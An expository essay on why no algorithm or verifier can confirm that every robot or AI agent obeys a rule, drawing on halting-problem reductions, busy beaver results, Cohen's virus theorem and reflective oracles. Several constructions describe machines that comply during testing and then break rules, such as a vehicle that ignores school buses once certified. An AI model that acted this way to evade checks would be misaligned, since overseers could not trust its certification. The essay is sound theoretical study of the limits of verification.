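| Ethical | The human's score | Pointed out the correct button when the human headed for the wrong one, and otherwise did not interfere |
| Competitive | The assistant's own score | Went to the correct button itself, whatever the human did |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the correct one, and otherwise did nothing |

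The aggressive assistant perceives and predicts exactly as the ethical one does. It needs the same knowledge of what the human wants, but uses that knowledge to make her lose.

The experiment doesn't fully match the 2021 definition, because the changed line evaluates options instead of carrying them out, and Vanderelst and Winfield did not change it during a trial. But one could write the assistant's program so that its action section includes choosing the best-valued option. The assistant also re-evaluates its options about once a second, so a change between two evaluations would not interrupt it. The definition therefore requires little that a working robot doesn't already have.

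### The vehicle with a machine inside

Given a non-trivial rule P, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann build a robot whose obedience depends on whether a *Turing machine* ever halts, or finishes its computation. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that follows a finite table of rules and stores its data on an unlimited tape. We can number all such machines 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write M_x for machine number x running on input x. K is the set of all numbers x for which M_x halts. No algorithm can decide, for every x, whether x belongs to K.

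For each x there is a robot program τ_x. When it starts, it sets a switch b to "true" and loads the starting position of M_x. Then it repeats this cycle:

1. It senses its surroundings just as ρ would.
2. It plans as ρ would. If b is true, it issues ρ's own actions. If b is false, it issues the alternatives.
3. It carries out the action. If b is still true, it also advances M_x by 100 steps and stores the position that M_x has reached. If M_x has halted, it sets b to "false".

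This is a valid robot program because it runs M_x in 100-step portions. Every cycle ends on time, however long M_x runs, and someone watching the vehicle sees nothing unusual.

If M_x never halts, b stays true for ever. The robot then acts exactly like ρ, so it satisfies P. If M_x halts, the robot switches to the alternative actions in the next cycle, and by the definition of non-triviality some of its possible runs then break P. So

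τ_x satisfies P if and only if x is not in K.

For any given x, τ_x can be written out mechanically. An algorithm that could tell whether any given robot always satisfies P could therefore be used on τ_x to find out whether M_x halts. No algorithm can do this for every x, so no algorithm can tell for every robot whether it always satisfies P. This is the first theorem of the 2021 report, and it holds for every rule that is non-trivial in the report's sense. Requiring structured code doesn't help, because τ_x is already a structured program.

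An observer who reads τ_x will immediately find the alternative action, as with the vehicle that counts its deliveries. But whether b ever becomes false depends on M_x, not on anything about buses.

The theorem assumes that the robot has potentially unbounded memory, since the stored position of M_x may grow without limit. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann concede that this assumption is too strong in practice, even for robots with many terabytes of memory. They hold that the theorem at least shows what kind of limits an observer may face.

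### Thirteen hours with five states, and no waiting time with six

The longest time an observer could have to wait for a program to halt is known for very small machines. The *busy beaver* value S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states (the rows of its rule table) and two symbols can make before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could show that this was the maximum. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that it was, using Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

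Suppose the delivery vehicle runs this machine in place of M_x, completing ten cycles a second and advancing the machine by 1,000 steps a second. The machine halts in cycle 471,769, about 13.1 hours (47,177 seconds) after the vehicle starts. The vehicle waits behind every stopped bus until then and passes them afterwards. It could therefore complete a twelve-hour road test without a fault and break the law about an hour later.

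The vehicle wouldn't need special hardware. A machine can reach at most one new tape cell per step, and each cell holds a 0 or a 1, so six megabytes of memory is enough for the tape.

An observer who reads the program doesn't have to wait 13 hours, because an ordinary computer can run the machine separately and much faster. Thanks to Blanchard and colleagues, the observer can also tell when a machine will never halt. If a five-state machine that started on a blank tape is still running after 47,176,870 steps, it will run for ever, and a vehicle that contains it will always wait for buses. Compliance is therefore decidable for vehicles that contain such machines.

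Reaching this conclusion required a proof covering 181,385,789 machines. Algorithms that each recognise one kind of endless behaviour settled almost all the machines that never halt, but 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of these, "Skelet #1", falls into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. At 1,000 steps a second, the vehicle would take more than 10⁴¹ years to reach that point.

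With six states the situation is far worse. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*, the longest known run of a six-state machine that halts takes more than

10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10 steps.

A double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰, or a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. 10↑↑4 has far more digits than the universe has atoms, as Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) explains. The six-state record is a tower whose height is itself a tower, and the height of that second tower is a third tower, made of tens and slightly over eight levels high. This record is only a lower bound on S(6). On 30 October 2026, 608 six-state machines were still undecided, not counting equivalent ones.

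A vehicle with the record machine inside does not satisfy the school-bus rule, because the machine halts and the vehicle then passes buses. No log will ever show this. No physical vehicle could run the machine to its end, because it would run out of memory. A six-state machine that uses m cells of tape has at most 6 × m × 2^m configurations, and it would loop for ever if it repeated one. A machine that halts after so many steps must therefore use an enormous amount of tape. The formal verdict "does not satisfy P" applies to an idealised vehicle with unlimited memory. What a real vehicle would do when its memory was full depends on the rest of its program.

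### From one robot to any two

The 2021 definition requires a robot that can swap its actions while running. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen drop this requirement in 2022. They start from non-triviality in the basic sense, which means that some robot M satisfies P and some robot N, possibly a completely different machine, does not. Only an idle robot has to be combinable with others. This is a modest requirement, because an idle robot takes no outward action, and a few extra instructions in another robot's program can do its internal computing.

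In exchange, the rule has to meet a condition that they call *regularity*. A rule P is regular if:

- a run that breaks P still breaks it when any finite period of idling comes first, and
- an entirely idle run that breaks P still breaks it when any finite period of activity comes first.

In short, earlier idleness never repairs a violation, and earlier activity never makes up for doing nothing ever after.

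The school-bus rule is regular. If a run contains the pair (bus, drive), it still contains that pair after a period of idling. The second condition doesn't apply, since an idle vehicle never drives and so never breaks the rule. "Answer every request at some time" is also regular. An idle run breaks it if it contains a request, because the vehicle never answers that request, and nothing it did beforehand can change this. More generally, a rule of the form G ψ is regular whenever ψ refers only to the present and the future, because a run breaks the rule if its later part does.

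Let e be the number of any Turing machine. The proof constructs a robot R_e that satisfies P exactly if machine e never halts on input e. How to build R_e depends on whether an idle robot satisfies the rule.

*If an idle robot complies with the rule*, as is usual for prohibitions, R_e idles and advances machine e by a fixed number of steps in each cycle. If the machine halts, R_e starts behaving like N, the robot that breaks the rule.

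- If machine e never halts, R_e idles for ever, which complies.
- If machine e halts, every run of R_e is a finite period of idling followed by a run of N. N has a run that breaks P, and by the first condition the idling does not repair it. So R_e does not satisfy P.

*An idle robot does not comply.* This case covers duties to act. R_e behaves like M, the robot that satisfies the rule, while running machine e in the background. If e halts, R_e idles forever.

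- If machine e never halts, R_e always behaves like M, which complies.
- If machine e halts, every run of R_e is a finite period of activity followed by an idle run. Some idle run breaks P, and by the second condition the earlier activity does not make up for it. So R_e does not satisfy P.

In both cases,

R_e satisfies P if and only if e is not in K.

So if an algorithm could decide which robots satisfy P, it could also decide which numbers are in K, which is impossible. If a rule is trivial, an algorithm can decide which robots satisfy it, because the correct answer is the same for every robot. This gives the first theorem of the 2022 paper, that an algorithm can decide which robots satisfy a regular rule if and only if the rule is trivial.

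For the school-bus rule, R_e is a vehicle that stays in the depot while it computes, perhaps forever. If the computation ends, it drives off and ignores school buses. For the duty to answer requests, R_e is a robot that answers every request while it computes and stops answering if the computation ends. A vehicle that never leaves the depot has no practical use, but a general method must give the right verdict on it too.

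The proof depends on machine e running independently of everything the robot meets, which Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call a closed process. If e halts, it halts in every run of R_e, whatever street the robot is on, so choosing the street doesn't help the observer.

The other assumption is that every robot in the family either has a universal processor, one that can do whatever a Turing machine can, or can hand closed processes over to an outside computer that reports back when they finish. A vehicle with a small, fixed memory could therefore still fall under the theorem if it is connected to a server with unlimited memory. The proof does not work if the vehicle and everything it relies on have a fixed, finite memory.

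### Rules that one good deed can satisfy

Regularity excludes some ordinary duties, such as a rule that the vehicle must report to the traffic authority at least once. An idle run breaks this rule, but adding a single cycle with a report at the start makes the whole run comply. The second condition therefore fails, and the 2022 theorem doesn't apply. The 2021 proof doesn't cover this rule either, because it needs violations to remain possible however late the swap comes, and a vehicle that has already reported can no longer break the rule.

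Compliance with such duties is undecidable. Neither paper treats this case, but a direct argument proves it. Suppose a vehicle idles while it runs machine e step by step, and sends its one report if the machine halts. The vehicle reports in every run if the machine halts and never reports otherwise, so it satisfies the rule if and only if e *is* in K. An algorithm that decided compliance would therefore again decide K.

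Regularity is thus sufficient but not necessary for undecidability. Compliance corresponds to never halting for regular rules but to halting for the duty to report once, which affects what an algorithm can still confirm.

### What an algorithm can confirm

Violations of the school-bus rule are semi-decidable, so undecidability already implies that no algorithm can confirm every robot that complies. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note that their proof gives the same conclusion for every regular, non-trivial rule. An algorithm that confirmed every complying robot would confirm R_e whenever machine e never halts, so non-halting would be semi-decidable. Since halting is also semi-decidable, the halting problem would then be decidable, which is impossible.

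Therefore, any algorithm that lists only robots that comply with the rule will miss some compliant robots, even if it runs forever.

Searching through ever longer sequences of situations eventually finds every robot that violates the school-bus rule. This works only if the observer can recognise a violation in a finite log, so the asymmetry between detecting violations and certifying obedience holds for checkable prohibitions, not for rules in general.

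If any sequence of situations can occur, the duty to report once has the opposite asymmetry, because an observer can always confirm compliance but cannot always confirm a violation. Suppose a vehicle reports in every run. Then there must be some number n such that it always reports within n cycles. Otherwise there would be sequences of every length that leave it silent. Those sequences form a tree with finitely many branches at each point, and an infinite tree of this kind contains an infinite path. Along that path the vehicle would never report, which contradicts the assumption. The observer can therefore simulate all sequences of one cycle, then of two, and so on, and will confirm compliance on reaching n. An algorithm that could confirm every violator could also confirm every machine that never halts, which no algorithm can do.

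The theorem rules out an algorithm that confirms every robot that obeys the rule "answer every request at some time". No algorithm can confirm every violator either. A vehicle could be programmed to ignore requests until machine e halts and then answer in every cycle. It would break the rule if and only if e never halts, and no algorithm can confirm every machine that never halts.

Similar arguments settle the other rules a drafter might write for the delivery vehicle. The table assumes that any sequence of situations can occur and that memory is unlimited.

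| Rule | Can an algorithm confirm every robot that breaks it? | Can an algorithm confirm every robot that obeys it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never drive when a stopped school bus is ahead | Yes | No |
| Answer every request within two cycles | Yes | No |
| Report to the authority at least once | No | Yes |
| Answer every request at some time | No | No |
| Give way to pedestrians from two groups alike | Yes | No |

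For the last rule, the observer can simulate the program on pairs of sequences that differ only in the pedestrian's group and look for a difference in the actions. But no algorithm can confirm every robot that obeys, because a vehicle could treat the groups alike until machine e halts and unequally from then on.

For the four rules about single runs, these verdicts follow the same pattern as those a monitor can reach from a log. But a "yes" in the right-hand column applies to the whole robot, whereas a monitor's "fulfilled" applies to one run. The program may also be simple enough for a proof, but its text does not provide a general procedure for the cells marked "No".

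### Related results about AI programs

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2016) applies the same idea to artificial intelligence. Its question is whether an algorithm can determine if a program will harm humans. The paper defines a program, HaltHarm, that takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and then harms humans. HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts on I, so a test for harmfulness would solve the halting problem.

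HaltHarm is simpler than τ_x because it runs T to the end before doing anything else, which a robot with a bounded cycle cannot do. The HaltHarm result also concerns only one property, harm, whereas the two robot theorems cover every rule that meets their conditions. Both use the same basic method, and τ_x is in effect a HaltHarm that does its computation a part at a time and behaves lawfully in the meantime.

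In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) study AI agents in which a language model repeatedly decides which program a computer should run next and then reads the result. In their main example, an agent has the computer run a harmless program p and, if p finishes, a dangerous program q. The agent is unsafe on a given input exactly when p halts on that input. Franco and Gershenson conclude that no algorithm can decide which agents are safe on a fixed input, and that no procedure can list the safe ones. This holds even for agents that always reach their next decision, because the undecidability comes from the computer that runs the programs. A robot that idles until an outside computer reports back, and then misbehaves, works in nearly the same way.

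They count a program as dangerous if it behaves like a known dangerous program, however it is written. By Rice's theorem, whether a program meets this definition is undecidable. An observer with a complete record of what the agent asked the computer to run may therefore still be unable to tell whether a violation has occurred. Under the school-bus rule, anyone who reads the log can see the pair (bus, drive).

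Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a gatekeeper that must approve or reject programs from their code. As in the table, every violation of a prohibition is confirmable, but no method can confirm every safe program as safe. The results also match the table for the duty always to answer eventually, where neither compliance nor violation is confirmable. They differ from the table for confidentiality, which requires a program to publish the same output whichever of two secrets it holds. Checking this rule means comparing two runs, as with the equal treatment of pedestrians, but Pérez-Acle proves that not even violations are confirmable. If one run has published less than the other, it may have stopped or it may just be slow. Requiring a robot to output something in every cycle, even if only nil, removes this ambiguity.

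*The Unverifiability of AGI Alignment* takes the shortcut that Wiedermann and van Leeuwen avoid.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a preprint, applies Rice's theorem directly to AI systems that can carry out any computation, and concludes that every non-trivial alignment property of such a system is undecidable. Rice's theorem covers properties of the function that a program computes from input to output, so extending the conclusion to a system that acts continuously and never delivers a final output requires an additional construction like those for robots.

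### The objection about one given vehicle

A certifier usually has to judge one vehicle running one program, not all possible robots. A theorem about all programs does not imply that this particular program can't be proved to obey the rules. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes a similar point about Alfonseca and colleagues, who prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

The objection is correct, and the five-state machines are good evidence for it. No algorithm decides halting in general, yet Blanchard and colleagues settled all 181,385,789 cases. Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million random programs also suggest that the obstacle is not typical and comes from programs designed to cause it. A manufacturer who wants a certificate has no reason to make braking depend on an unrelated Turing machine.

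Still, there are individual vehicles that nobody can currently certify. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state Turing machine that searches for a counterexample and halts if it finds one. A vehicle that waits for school buses until this machine halts satisfies the school-bus rule if and only if the conjecture is true. The vehicle's program is short and can be read in full, but certifying the vehicle would require proving the conjecture, which has been open since 1742. The six-state machine Antihydra could be used instead. It almost certainly never halts, according to Quanta Magazine, but nobody has been able to prove this.

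An observer may fail to find a proof because none exists in the axioms they use. Most mathematicians accept a set of axioms called Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF. Blanchard and colleagues mention a machine with 748 states that searches through all proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a contradiction. If this machine is put into the vehicle, the vehicle obeys the rule forever if and only if ZF is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel proved that if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. In that case, the vehicle always waits for buses, but no proof in ZF can establish that it does. An observer who accepts stronger axioms may be able to certify this vehicle, but the same construction applied to those axioms yields another vehicle that the observer cannot certify.

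Pérez-Acle gives a version of this for certifiers of any kind. If a set of checkable rules is n bits long and never approves a non-compliant program, it fails to approve some compliant program that is only about n bits long.

A certifier who may also answer "not proven" can still reject the Goldbach vehicle without claiming that it breaks the law, and can ask the manufacturer for a program without the machine.

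## Predicting or testing a robot that can see the verdict

None of the vehicles described so far reacts to the observer. A robot that can find out the observer's verdict can make it wrong more simply, by doing the opposite, and doesn't need an unsolved computation inside it.

Fred Cohen used this idea in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) to prove that no perfect virus detector exists. He supposed that a procedure D could tell whether any given program is a virus, meaning that it infects other programs. He then described a program that runs D on its own code and makes D's result wrong. If D returns "virus", the program infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If D returns "not a virus", the program infects other programs, so it is one.

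The program that defeats D is written for D, and another detector may classify it correctly. Cohen stresses that some detection scheme can find any particular virus, although every scheme can be evaded by some virus. For example, if a scheme looks for viruses whose first line is 1234567, an attacker could evade it by changing that line to 123456. Proving that a single virus can evade every detector would be a stronger result, and 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) lists the existence of undetectable viruses separately from Cohen's theorem.

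### One robot about to influence another

The second theorem of the 2021 report applies a similar argument to a robot that is about to influence another robot. Here the observer asks only whether the robot's next action towards the other robot complies with the rule, not whether the robot will obey the rule forever.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann say that robot X *targets* robot Y when each knows that the other is present and X intends to send Y an instruction meant to change what Y does, usually for the worse. For example, a delivery vehicle might tell another which way to go around an obstacle. The observer wants to know whether sending the instruction complies with P.

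In general, the instruction that X's program computes may depend on everything X has stored. The model restricts this when Y faces a situation on a list H of *exceptional situations*, which might include those that arise in an operating room, on the approach to a traffic light, or in the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which any choice leads to harm. The instruction may then depend only on Y's program, Y's internal state and the situation Y faces. An algorithm must be able to tell whether a situation is on the list, and a robot in such a situation must have both an action the observer approves of and one the observer disapproves of.

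Four inputs are then enough to determine the instruction. A *P-module* is any tool, in hardware or software, that takes these inputs and answers "yes" if sending the instruction complies with P and "no" if it does not. A call to the module has the form

Mod(X, Y, q, Z),

where X and Y are the two robots' programs, q is Y's internal state as X senses it, and Z is the situation that Y faces. The module must answer in finite time, and it may not answer "I don't know". It may be an algorithm, or a black box that nobody understands.

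The module applies one observer's interpretation of the rule. If two observers disagree about what is ethical, their modules may give different answers, but each module has to be right only by its own observer's standards. The theorem therefore does not depend on disagreement about ethics.

It does depend on a new version of non-triviality. A rule P is non-trivial for interactions if H contains a situation Z in which sending one instruction, I₁, always complies with P and sending another, I₂, never does. This must hold for every pair of robots, whatever their internal states.

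Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann give the example of a robot in a trolley-like situation that can go left or right. The observer considers it ethical to go left or advise going left, and unethical to go right or advise going right. I₁ is then "go left" and I₂ is "go right". For legal rules, their example is incitement, since urging someone to commit an illegal act is usually illegal too.

This version fits only rules that judge the act of sending an instruction by its content, not by what the receiver does next. If the other robot always does the opposite of what it hears, telling it to go right would have the better outcome, but the definition still requires "go right" to break the rule.

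### A robot that meets its copy

Suppose that a P-module exists and that robots can call it. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann take the program of an ordinary robot and change how it targets other robots in situation Z. The result is a robot A. When A targets a robot B that faces Z, and B's program is no longer than A's, A does the following:

1. It retrieves B's program.
2. It calls Mod(B, B, q, Z), where q is B's current state. This call asks whether a robot with B's program would comply if it targeted B.
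3. If the answer is "yes", A sends "go right".
4. If the answer is "no", A sends "go left".

For most robots B, this causes no problem. If B's program always sends "go left", for example, the module answers "yes" in step 2, so A sends "go right" and breaks the rule. An observer judging A's action makes a different call, Mod(A, B, q, Z), and the module can correctly answer "no".

Now suppose a sender A₁ targets a receiver A₂, and both robots run program A. The call in step 2 then becomes Mod(A, A, q, Z). The observer makes the same call to judge A₁'s action. The module is deterministic, meaning it always returns the same answer for the same inputs, so A₁ and the observer get the same answer.

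| Answer to Mod(A, A, q, Z) | What the answer claims | What A₁ sends |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | A₁'s instruction complies | "Go right", which does not comply |
| "No" | A₁'s instruction does not comply | "Go left", which complies |

Both answers are wrong, so no P-module that A can call is right in every case. The program doesn't have to contain its own text, because A₁ gets that text from A₂.

To make the meeting possible, the model assumes that every valid program runs on at least one robot, that several robots may share a program, and that a robot will sometimes carry out any command that applies to its situation.

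The theorem also applies to robots with limited memory. A P-module is *feasible* if every call finishes within time and memory bounded in terms of the size of its inputs. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann call this working "at robot-scale", because a robot can then use the module within reasonable memory limits. The condition on the length of B's program keeps the inputs small enough for A. Their Theorem 2 states that no feasible module, algorithmic or not, can always give the right answer for a rule that is non-trivial for interactions. If robots have no memory limit, the same proof also rules out modules that are not feasible. Neither version uses the halting problem.

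If the module is a computer program, the obvious design is to simulate X's planning and check which instruction comes out. When X is A and Y is a copy, the simulation reaches step 2 and calls the module, which starts another simulation, and so on without end. A time limit would stop the regress, but the module would then have to give some answer, and A₁ would do the opposite.

A clear rule does not avoid the theorem. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann recommend that lawmakers write rules that leave no room for meaningful alternative opinions, and they give the rules of chess as an example. But advising a robot to make a legal move complies with the rules of chess and advising it to make an illegal one does not, so there is still a suitable pair of instructions. Their recommendation works only if one declares that the forbidden instruction isn't a meaningful option.

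The impossibility also disappears once the instruction has been sent. If A₁ has sent "go right", an observer who reads the message knows that it breaks the rule. A tool that receives the finished instruction as a fifth input can also judge it, because A would have to choose an instruction before calling the tool. Theorem 2 thus limits what an observer can predict about an action, but not whether an observer can judge an action that is already known.

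### A vehicle that breaks the law once certified

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022) again ask whether a robot always satisfies P, this time with a better-equipped observer. Their tester, called a *P-verifier*, reads the robot's complete program, stages a finite series of situations and then answers "yes" or "no". The robot can also see the verifier's progress, including the final verdict.

They also require the verifier to be consistent. If it answers "no" after one test of a robot, it must answer "no" after any other test it could have chosen for that robot. The same then holds for "yes".

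For the school-bus rule, a vehicle can defeat the verifier by staying in the depot until it receives a "yes", then driving off and ignoring school buses. To do this, it only needs to store whether it has been certified.

The general construction takes the two robots from the proof of the 2022 paper's first theorem and replaces the end of a computation with the arrival of the certificate. The rule must again be regular and non-trivial in the basic sense, so some robot M satisfies it and some robot N does not.

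- If an idle robot complies with the rule, the new robot R idles until it receives a "yes" and then behaves like N.
- If an idle robot does not comply, R behaves like M until it receives a "yes" and then idles for ever.

In short, R obeys the rule unless the verifier certifies it. Suppose a verifier tests R.

If the verifier answers "yes", R changes its behaviour after the test, and at least one possible continuation breaks the rule. Because the rule is regular, R's earlier compliance doesn't undo the violation. R therefore does not satisfy P, and the verifier's answer is wrong.

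*If the verifier answers "no"*, then by consistency it would have answered "no" after any other test. R therefore never receives a "yes", whether or not a run includes a verifier. This means R never changes its behaviour, so it satisfies P and the verifier's answer is wrong.

The consistency requirement matters in the second case. Without it, the verifier might answer "no" after one test although a different test would have led it to answer "yes". R would then have a run in which it receives a certificate and breaks the rule, so the "no" would be correct. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call the requirement quite strong, but it adds nothing for a verifier that is always right, because the choice of test doesn't affect whether R satisfies P.

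This theorem also applies to robots without universal processors. The proof about background computations doesn't cover ordinary vehicles with a small, fixed memory, but they can still store a verdict and act on it.

An engineer who read the vehicle's program would notice the instruction to ignore buses after certification, and the verifier might too. But the verifier must answer "yes" or "no". If it answers "no" because of that instruction, the vehicle stays in the depot forever and so obeys the rule, which makes the answer wrong. This mistake harms nobody, and a regulator who may also answer "not proven" can avoid it.

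### Asking what the robot would do if certified

A certifier has good reason to ask instead whether the vehicle would obey the rule if it received a certificate. For the vehicle in the depot, the answer is no, and it stays no after the regulator announces it. This question treats the verdict as one more input to the robot, like the sight of a bus, and the observer examines what the program does for each value of that input.

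In *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, Jan Bergstra and Alban Ponse propose a similar change to Cohen's question. They consider whether a program will access a forbidden resource. A forecasting tool, like Cohen's detector, has to predict what the program will do after the program receives the tool's answer. If the program stops when the tool predicts an access, and accesses the resource when the tool predicts none, every forecast is wrong.

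Their alternative tool checks only one of the program's two possible continuations. If that continuation is secure, the tool answers "ok" and the program follows it. Otherwise the program takes the other continuation, which the tool has not checked. Even if this leads to forbidden access, the negative answer is still correct, because it applied only to the continuation that the program did not take.

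Bergstra and Ponse show that an algorithm can always compute the answer for programs with a finite number n of states, in a number of steps proportional to n. The algorithm follows both branches after every test and looks for a forbidden access. This does not work in general if a program can use an unlimited tape. It also fails if the tool has to count running for ever as a hazard, because the tool would then have to solve the halting problem.

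The conditional question solves only the difficulty caused by announcing the verdict. A vehicle could receive its certificate, run the regulator's checking tool on its program, and then do the opposite of what the tool predicted. It would need a copy of the tool, or a connection to it, and enough computing power to use it.

### What "algorithmic or otherwise" covers

The theorems are presented as excluding every deterministic tool. The 2021 report says "algorithmic or otherwise", and the 2022 paper says that there is no verifier "of whatever kind". But the proofs require A to call the module and R to receive the verdict, so they do not rule out an all-knowing observer whose verdict never reaches R. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann argue that if a module could reconstruct a robot's reasoning, "nothing prevents a robot from utilizing the very module in its decisioning", though in practice several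 things might.

The tool could be too large for a robot to run. Suppose robots have little memory and no outside connection, while the observer has a data centre. Each robot computes its next instruction in finite time, so the observer can simulate the computation and read the result before the robot sends it. No robot can call the data centre, so the simulation never calls it either, and there is no regress. If the observer can tell whether a given instruction complies, this gives a correct P-module for all these robots. It doesn't contradict Theorem 2 of the 2021 paper, because the module is not feasible at robot scale. But if the robots could send queries to the data centre, one of them could behave like A.

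The observer could also keep the verdict secret. The vehicle in the depot would then never receive its "yes" and would never break the rule, so a privately held "yes" would be correct. But certification decides whether the vehicle may go into use, so its program could treat being on a public road as evidence of a "yes" and then break the rule. The observer would therefore have to hide everything that depends on the verdict from the vehicle.

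Keeping the tool secret doesn't make it correct for every robot. The theorem covers all possible robot programs, and if the tool is an algorithm small enough for a robot to run, one of these programs contains an exact copy of it, even if nobody knows which. Secrecy still has practical value, because a dishonest manufacturer who has never seen the tool would probably be unable to write that program.

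An observer whose tool is not an algorithm, and which no robot can consult, escapes both proofs completely. A standard theoretical example is an *oracle* for the halting problem, an imaginary device that says correctly whether any ordinary program halts. With its help, an observer could certify any ordinary vehicle for the school-bus rule:

1. Write a program that searches through ever longer sequences of situations and halts if it finds a violation.
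2. Ask the oracle whether this program halts.
3. If it does, the vehicle does not satisfy the rule. If it does not, the vehicle satisfies the rule.

This would settle the case of the vehicle that waits for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and of every τ_x and R_e from the proofs about reading programs. It would also settle the case of the vehicle that changes its behaviour when it hears the verdict, as long as the observer does not announce the verdict.

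The method fails when the vehicles can use the oracle too. The search in step 1 would then have to simulate calls to the oracle and would no longer be an ordinary program, so the oracle's guarantee would not apply to it. More broadly, *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) notes that a machine with a halting oracle can predict an ordinary machine but cannot in general predict another machine with the same oracle.

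The phrase "of whatever kind" is therefore correct for tools that the robot can use or whose answers it can learn. The observer needs an advantage over the robot, and even a large advantage may not be enough if the observer relies on algorithms. The first theorem of each paper doesn't assume that the robot knows anything about the observer, so no algorithm, however large or secret, can correctly judge every vehicle with access to unlimited memory.

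### Tools that answer at random

Both theorems concern deterministic tools. In the 2021 proof, this ensures that A₁ and the observer get the same answer to the same question. Suppose instead that the module answers "yes" with probability x, independently each time anyone calls it. A₁ sends "go left" if its own call returns "no", which has probability 1 − x. The observer's answer is right in two cases: the observer gets "yes" and A₁ gets "no", or the observer gets "no" and A₁ gets "yes". The probability that the observer is right is therefore

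x(1 − x) + (1 − x)x = 2x(1 − x).

This is at most 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 only when x = 1/2. A deterministic module (x = 0 or 1) is always wrong about A₁. A random module can be right at most half the time, which the observer could also achieve by tossing a coin. If A₁ can read the same answer the observer receives, this advantage disappears.

Randomness helps much more with the vehicle that waits for a certificate. Suppose the verifier answers "yes" in 1% of its tests of this vehicle and "no" in the rest. In some possible runs, the vehicle receives a certificate and drives past buses, so it does not satisfy the rule. The right answer is therefore "no", which the verifier gives 99% of the time. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's consistency requirement excludes such a verifier. Its errors also matter more than those of a verifier that always refuses, because in the other 1% of tests it certifies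 a vehicle that will ignore school buses.

The observer and A₁ are in effect playing *Matching Pennies*, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Fallenstein and colleagues imagine two players that are deterministic programs, each with the other's code. If both could predict each other, the losing player would always do better by switching, so no pair of choices fits both predictions. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither program finishes. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the economist Ken Binmore, who observed that a machine may be able to predict its opponents from a complete description, but not perfectly while it is also playing the game.

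In game theory, the players can randomise. In Matching Pennies, the only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, is for both to choose heads with probability 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues also use randomisation to define an oracle that can answer questions about machines that consult it.

A *reflective oracle* O takes a machine M that outputs 0 or 1 and a probability p, which must be a fraction. Roughly, the question is whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must meet two conditions:

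- If M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability smaller than p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds make its answers consistent. M may call O while it runs. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets these conditions for every machine that, with probability 1, halts with one of the two outputs.

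Now suppose a robot L does the opposite of what the oracle predicts it will do. Output 1 means "go left" and output 0 means "go right". L calls O(L, 1/2) and outputs 1 if the answer is 0, and 0 if the answer is 1. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, then L outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

- If 1 − x were greater than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 with certainty. Then x = 1 and 1 − x = 0, a contradiction.
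- If 1 − x were smaller than 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 with certainty. Then x = 0 and 1 − x = 1, also a contradiction.
- If 1 − x is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random. With x = 1/2, everything is consistent.

So L sends "go left" half the time and "go right" half the time, and none of the oracle's answers about it are false. By trying other values of p, an observer can determine L's probability as precisely as desired. For example, the oracle always answers 1 for p = 0.49 and 0 for p = 0.51. But the observer doesn't learn which instruction L will send this time.

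The probability also depends on how the robot's designer writes the question. If L calls O(L, 0.99) instead, the same argument shows that it sends "go left" with probability 0.99. The observer could learn this figure and perhaps consider it good enough. But it would not show that L always obeys the rule, because a robot with a 1% chance of violating the rule does not satisfy P.

Nobody can build a full reflective oracle, but some of its answers are computable. If a finite set of machines consult the oracle only about one another, and only a bounded number of times, one can construct a finite game whose Nash equilibria give suitable answers. For L alone, the construction of Fallenstein and colleagues gives a three-player game.

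For machines in general, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that reflective oracles can be *limit-computable*, meaning that an algorithm can produce successive approximations that converge to the true values. At every stage, an observer using the algorithm would have an estimate of the probability that the robot will comply, but would not know how far off it was.

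### The philosophers' version

Philosophers have discussed devices that defy prediction since the 1960s. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven argued that some systems are unpredictable in principle even if they are deterministic, meaning that their present state and the laws of nature fix everything they will do. Such a system either receives the prediction or calculates it by repeating the predictor's work, and then does something else. The vehicle that waits for its certificate receives the verdict, while A₁ calculates it by calling the module.

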